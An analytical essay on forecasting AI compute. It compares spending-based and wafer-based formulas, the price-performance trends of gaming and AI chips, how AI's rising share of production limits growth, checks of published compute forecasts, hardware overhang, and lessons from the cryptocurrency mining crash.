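The shortage will probably be long but not permanent. IDC expects relief in the second half of 2028 at the earliest, and its February forecast showed no return to 2025 prices in any year it covered. How long the shortage lasts depends mostly on whether AI's demand for memory keeps growing faster than supply. If demand stops outpacing supply, makers can switch wafers from HBM back to ordinary DRAM within months. Each gigabyte of HBM they stop making would free enough wafer area for nearly three gigabytes of DRAM for phones and PCs, so the shortage could quickly turn into a glut.

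## What does this history imply for forecasts of AI compute?

Forecasters usually predict AI compute either from what buyers will spend or from what factories can make. Consumer demand affects both.

### Two formulas

The spending formula is

new AI compute = spending on AI chips × performance per dollar

and the factory formula is

new AI compute = wafers made × AI's share of them × performance per wafer

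"New AI compute" means the capacity of the chips sold in a year. The installed stock is the capacity sold over several years, minus the capacity of chips that owners have retired.

Both formulas describe the same chips, so they give the same answer if the inputs are right. If buyers double their spending but factories can make only 50% more, sellers raise their prices and performance per dollar falls by 25% (1.5 / 2 = 0.75). A forecaster who had assumed the usual improvement in performance per dollar would predict far too much compute. The factory formula predicts too much when buyers don't want everything the factories could make. Calculating both and using the lower result is safer.

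Epoch AI has estimated quarterly spending on AI chips and the performance each dollar bought. Adding up the quarters gives the spending formula for two recent years, in constant 2025 dollars:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips, $ billion | 39 | 120 | 196 |
| Growth in spending | | 3.1-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Growth in performance per dollar | | 1.2-fold | 1.9-fold |
| Growth in compute sold | | 3.8-fold | 3.1-fold |

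The figures in the 2025 column depend on the numerical precision used to rate chips. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits it works on, which gives a high rating to NVIDIA's GB300 because it is unusually fast at 4 bits. If the GB300 is rated on its 8-bit speed instead, performance per dollar rose about 1.7-fold in 2025 and compute sold rose 2.7-fold.

Consumer demand used to affect the spending formula mainly through performance per dollar, because sales of games hardware and phones helped pay for better chip designs and manufacturing processes. It now also affects the formula through the price of parts that consumer devices share with AI servers, such as memory. On TrendForce's forecast, the major cloud companies' capital spending grows 50% in 2027, but so much of it goes to memory that their spending on everything else falls by about 9%. A forecaster who multiplied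 the 50% increase by the historical trend in performance per dollar would miss this.

Consumer demand affects all three terms of the factory formula. Phone orders helped pay for the factories and for the processes that raised performance per wafer. AI's share is what remains after phones, PCs, cars and other products.

### Do gaming and AI chips still improve together?

For many years, forecasters could use gaming cards to estimate how fast AI hardware would get cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and finds that 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For the 26 GPUs used in well-known machine-learning projects, it doubled every 2.07 years. The difference was not statistically significant, and Epoch AI suspected that part of it came from laboratories choosing better GPUs over time.

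The table shows these results as annual growth rates and adds later estimates. The gaming row uses the launch prices and speeds of the GeForce 8800 GTX and the RTX 5090.

| Chips | Period | Arithmetic | Growth in speed per dollar, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs of all kinds | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% |
| GPUs used in machine learning | 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 40% |
| NVIDIA's top gaming cards | 2006–2025 | 32-bit | 28% |
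| NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 32-bit | 31% |
| NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs | 2007–2025 | 16-bit | 41% |
| AI chips, weighted by spending | 2023–2025 | Mixed | 49% |

The two data-centre rows come from Del Sozzo and colleagues, who also found that launch prices rose 14.8% a year. The last row is Epoch AI's inflation-adjusted figure, which is 45% before adjustment.

The 49% annual growth in AI chips' performance per dollar is weak evidence of a break with gaming cards, because it covers only three years and came in one jump. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. The gap is smaller over a longer period. Epoch AI puts the price of an A100, NVIDIA's main AI chip of 2020, at $12,000 and that of a B200 from late 2024 at $37,000. The B200 is eight times as fast at 8 bits, so speed per dollar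 rose about 24% a year. For gaming cards, it rose 20% a year from the RTX 3090 of 2020 to the RTX 5090 of 2025.

The RTX 3090 was poor value when it came out, though, so comparing its successor with it overstates the improvement in speed per dollar. The RTX 3080, from the same generation, had 84% of the 3090's speed for less than half the price. From the RTX 3080 to the RTX 5080, speed per dollar rose only about 7% a year. Gaming cards are therefore still improving, but probably more slowly per dollar than AI chips, so forecasters should no longer use one as a stand-in for the other.

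The AI trend has weaknesses of its own:

- **Precision.** Designers have gone from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and 4, and they cannot keep halving. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that "Huang's law", a claim of very rapid GPU progress named after NVIDIA's chief executive, comes out at nearly double their own rate because it mixes precisions.
- **Profit margins.** Epoch AI prices Google's TPUs at what Google pays its suppliers and NVIDIA's GPUs at what customers pay NVIDIA. On that basis, a dollar spent on a sixth-generation TPU buys 2.5 times as much performance as one spent on a GB300. If TPUs take a larger share of spending, average performance per dollar will rise even if no chip gets better.
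- **Memory.** Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar rose less than 8% a year, far more slowly than arithmetic speed.

Arithmetic speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long, multi-step tasks, grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### When AI's share stops rising

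The factory formula contains a trap for anyone who extends a recent trend. Suppose that in one year AI's share of wafers doubles, the number of wafers grows 15% and performance per wafer grows 30%. New AI compute then triples:

2 × 1.15 × 1.30 = 2.99

If AI's share of wafers stays the same the next year, growth drops to about 1.5-fold (1.15 × 1.30), even though factories and chip designers improve as quickly as before. In the table, AI starts with 10 of every 100 wafers, and its share doubles until it reaches 80%.

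| Year | Wafers | AI's share | Left for other products | New AI compute | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 90 | 10 | |
| 1 | 115 | 20% | 92 | 30 | 3.0-fold |
| 2 | 132 | 40% | 79 | 89 | 3.0-fold |
| 3 | 152 | 80% | 30 | 267 | 3.0-fold |
| 4 | 175 | 80% | 35 | 400 | 1.5-fold |
| 5 | 201 | 80% | 40 | 597 | 1.5-fold |

A forecaster in year 3 who expected annual output to triple every year for five more years would predict a 243-fold increase, whereas the formula gives an increase of about 7.5-fold.

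The change shows up in annual sales sooner than in the total number of installed chips. If output had also tripled every year before year 0, the installed stock would triple in year 3, double in year 4 and grow 1.75-fold in year 5.

Phone and PC makers would lose almost no wafers in the first two years, then about 60% of their wafers in year 3. They would bid up prices long before that, so AI's actual share would probably level off more gradually and at a lower level. If AI used between a tenth and a third of TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre wafers in 2025, as estimated earlier, its share could double at most one to three more times.

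Memory may limit growth sooner. Samsung's forecast implies that high-bandwidth memory's share of DRAM wafers will rise only about 1.5-fold in 2027. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, 16-bit speed grew 62% a year and memory size 23%, so speed per gigabyte rose about 1.3-fold a year. Multiplying 1.5 by 1.3 suggests that AI compute would roughly double in 2027, not counting any increase in the number of DRAM wafers or the memory on each.

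The same arithmetic applies to the share of AI chips that a single company uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. They would have 40% after about two and a half years and over 80% after five. From then on, they could grow no faster than the industry. Training runs face the same limit. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* shows that the compute used to train the largest language models is growing fivefold a year, twice as fast as sales of new AI compute.

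### Why growth slowed after 2023

Growth in AI compute has slowed. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. In the example, growth would slow like this if AI's share of production were rising less quickly. With the example's growth in wafers and performance, 2.5-fold growth would require the share to rise by about two-thirds a year. The share would then go from 20% to over 90% in three years, so 2.5-fold growth could not last much longer than that.

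However, AI chipmakers cannot have run out of leading-edge wafers. AI chips used perhaps 3% of TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre output in 2023, and even in 2025 most of those wafers went to other products. Epoch AI found in March 2026 that packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not processor dies, had limited AI chip production in 2025. AI chips already used most of TSMC's advanced packaging, so their makers could not get much more by taking capacity from phones.

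Slower growth in spending accounts for all of the slowdown in AI compute growth after 2023. Between the first and last quarters of 2023, spending on AI chips quadrupled while performance per dollar stayed flat. Over the next two years, spending roughly doubled each year and performance per dollar rose about 60% a year. These figures don't show whether demand or chip production limited growth, since a shortage of chips also limits how much buyers can spend.

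The simplest explanation is that 2023 was exceptional. ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022, companies were starting from a small base, and the H100 had just become available. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the total computing power of NVIDIA's AI chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019, so 2.5-fold growth may be close to normal. Epoch AI also suggests that signs of a further slowdown may only reflect the wait for NVIDIA's Rubin chips, which had no booked sales by July 2026.

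A single trend line hides changes in the growth rate. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated growth since 2022 at 3.3-fold a year, which is too low for 2023 and too high for the years after it. Over three years, 3.3-fold annual growth multiplies sales by 36, while 2.5-fold annual growth multiplies them by 16. The failed extrapolation from 2007 had the same flaw, because it applied the average growth rate of a fast period to a slower one.

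### Two published forecasts

The most detailed public forecast of AI compute is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. *Compute Forecast* uses a version of the factory formula. Dean expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory capacity to double each year, then reduced this to 1.65-fold because newer chips are harder to make. Multiplying by a 1.35-fold yearly improvement in chip efficiency gives growth of about 2.25-fold a year.

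Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which supports a scenario about Europe's place in AI, starts from the AI Futures Project's work and assumes slower growth. It measures compute by the electricity that data centres can draw.

| | Dean | Europe 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Packaging and memory capacity × chip efficiency | Earlier forecast, slowed and checked against the number of EUV machines |
| Main bottleneck | Packaging and memory to 2027, then wafers | EUV lithography |
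| Growth per year | 2.25-fold to 2027 | 2.2-fold now, falling to 1.25-fold by 2031 |
| Result | 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 | About 370 gigawatts by 2031 |

Both forecasts include the slowdown described in the wafer example. Dean expects growth in chip production to fall from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027, once AI chips require so many wafers that TSMC has to build factories for them. If efficiency keeps improving at the same rate, compute would then grow about 1.7-fold a year. Their agreement is weak evidence that the forecasts are right, though, because one is partly based on the other.

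The forecast in Europe 2031 also depends heavily on how much chipmaking capacity AI takes from consumer products. Europe 2031 estimates that the world's EUV machines could make chips for 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI compute between 2026 and 2031 if they made nothing else, and assumes AI gets half. Going from 30 gigawatts to 370 requires 340 gigawatts of new chips, or 39–44% of that capacity. If phones, PCs and other products kept 70%, the total would reach only 260 to 290 gigawatts. Growth in gigawatts understates growth in computing, because newer chips do more computing per watt.

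Dean's forecast is old enough to check. The estimates on the right come from Epoch AI's sales data and the earlier calculation for mid-2026.

| | Dean, million H100-equivalents | Estimated sales to date, million |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 8.5 | 7 |
| End of 2025 | 18 | 20 |
| Mid-2026 | 27 (interpolated) | 33 |
| End of 2026 | 40 | about 53 at the current growth rate |

The forecast for the end of 2025 was only 10% too low because two errors partly cancelled. Dean overestimated the starting stock by about a fifth, but predicted that it would roughly double in 2025, when it actually tripled. (Epoch AI's figure falls to about 16 million if only chips already running in data centres count.) By mid-2026 the stock was about a fifth above Dean's forecast. It now needs to grow only 2.1-fold a year to reach 100 million by the end of 2027.

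Dean was right about the bottleneck but underestimated spending. Dean forecast that spending on AI data centres would reach $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, while Epoch AI expected it to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026. This check of the forecast covers only the years when AI could still take capacity from other uses, so it provides no evidence yet for the predicted slowdown after 2027.

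Forecasts for later decades are based on much less evidence. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) gives 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP/s as a possible world total for AI chips in 2050. Reaching that total from 6.5 × 10²² FLOP/s in mid-2026 requires growth of only about 27% a year. Two years at the current rate would cover a third of the distance on a logarithmic scale.

### Do consumer devices belong in a hardware overhang?

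In 2010 Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* that AI could arrive more suddenly if the last thing missing was software rather than hardware. Hardware would keep getting cheaper while programmers searched for the right methods. When they succeeded, they could use the hardware already in place, which AI Impacts calls a hardware overhang, to run many copies of the program, or fewer copies at very high speed. If hardware was the last thing missing, the first such program would need an extremely expensive computer, and its effects would spread more slowly.

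The size of an overhang is roughly

copies = installed capacity × usable share × share that owners make available / capacity needed per copy

The two shares matter at least as much as installed capacity, which early discussions focused on. Naik's mistaken totals for installed capacity would have made the overhang look enormous.

In his 2014 notes, Naik doubted that much of the hardware was usable, because he thought people could not repurpose application-specific chips, which held nearly all of the world's capacity. CUDA had already made that out of date for GPUs, the largest part of the group, but it is correct for Bitcoin-mining ASICs. Whether a chip belongs in an overhang therefore depends first on whether people can reprogram it, and then on its memory.

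On the earlier estimates for mid-2026, using every phone and gaming GPU would add about 62% to the 8-bit capacity of the world's AI chips, as much as AI chip sales add in six months. More realistically, if a fifth of that extra capacity is in devices with enough memory for a useful model, and the owners of those devices make a tenth of their capacity available, the gain is about 1.2%, which AI chip sales add in five days. Both fractions are guesses, but volunteer projects have never come close to attracting a tenth of owners.

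Consumer devices could matter much more if a powerful model were small enough to fit on one. Owners could download the model and run it themselves, so nobody would have to recruit them. The devices would still add little to training, because home connections exchange updates slowly. Shiller notes that forecasts based on data-centre chips probably underestimate how much hardware can run AI models, but expects data centres to do most of the computing because they keep their chips busier.

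Data centres contain a larger overhang. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest served smaller companies or ran the systems that selected which posts and advertisements people saw. Owners could move those chips to a better model within weeks if doing so earned them more, without building new factories.

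The cluster that trains a model can also run it. If Reflection's cluster did arithmetic as fast when running Beam as it did when training it, it could generate about 37 million tokens per second, enough to keep six million people reading at once. Memory limits would reduce that number, but a company that can afford to train a model can still run many copies of it.

The original argument assumed that hardware would accumulate whether or not AI software improved. That was reasonable in 2010, when gamers and phone buyers paid for most of the growth. AI companies now buy most AI chips because the software already works, so hardware and software advance together. This weakens the claim that a pause in AI development would build up a dangerous overhang. A long pause would give companies less reason to buy chips, although factories would still improve and chips on order would still arrive.

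### What mining suggests about a fall in AI demand

Cryptocurrency mining is the clearest case of demand for computing hardware rising and collapsing within a few years. For forecasters, it mainly shows that sales can crash while the installed hardware keeps running. Most Bitcoin mining machines kept running when the coin's price more than halved.

Owners would be even slower to switch off AI chips. A B300, a recent NVIDIA chip, costs about $43,000, or $8,600 a year over five years. If it draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $1,200 a year. Ignoring staff and other running costs, a chip that just covered both costs could lose seven-eighths of its income before the owner would save money by switching it off. For a recent Bitcoin machine in late 2026, electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour took about 72% of income.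 A forecaster who expects AI demand to fall should therefore predict cheaper computing power rather than a shrinking supply.

Chip sales, by contrast, could fall even if people used AI more than ever. When installed computing capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, 62 of every 100 units of capacity at the end of the year are new. If capacity grows only 1.5-fold the next year, owners need 50 more units, so sales of capacity fall by a fifth. If each dollar also buys 49% more performance, spending falls by about 45%. Replacing retired chips would add little to sales because so few chips are old. Unsold inventory could deepen the fall, as it did for NVIDIA after the mining crash of 2018.

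The comparison with mining fails because another AI chip can do additional work, whereas another mining machine only takes income from the others. Customers may also find new uses for AI chips if prices fall. AI has no equivalent of the Merge, which ended Ethereum mining in a day. Demand for AI comes from many kinds of customer, and it was rising fast in early 2026. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter, and that the price of renting a GPU rose about 30% that year.

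Ethereum miners could also sell their cards to gamers, which AI companies cannot do. A B300 draws more power than most home computers can supply, needs a special server and has no video output. Surplus AI chips would go to smaller AI companies, universities and other users of data centres. Gamers would benefit only indirectly, as factories switched back to making memory and processors for consumer devices.

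Spending on AI chips is also much larger than spending on mining was. Ethereum miners spent about $15 billion on GPUs in the year and a half to March 2022, while buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025 alone. For years the largest buyers could pay from their profits, which made them less exposed than miners to a sudden loss of income. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 finding that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend on savings and on lenders, who could stop funding new chips even while the existing ones were fully booked.
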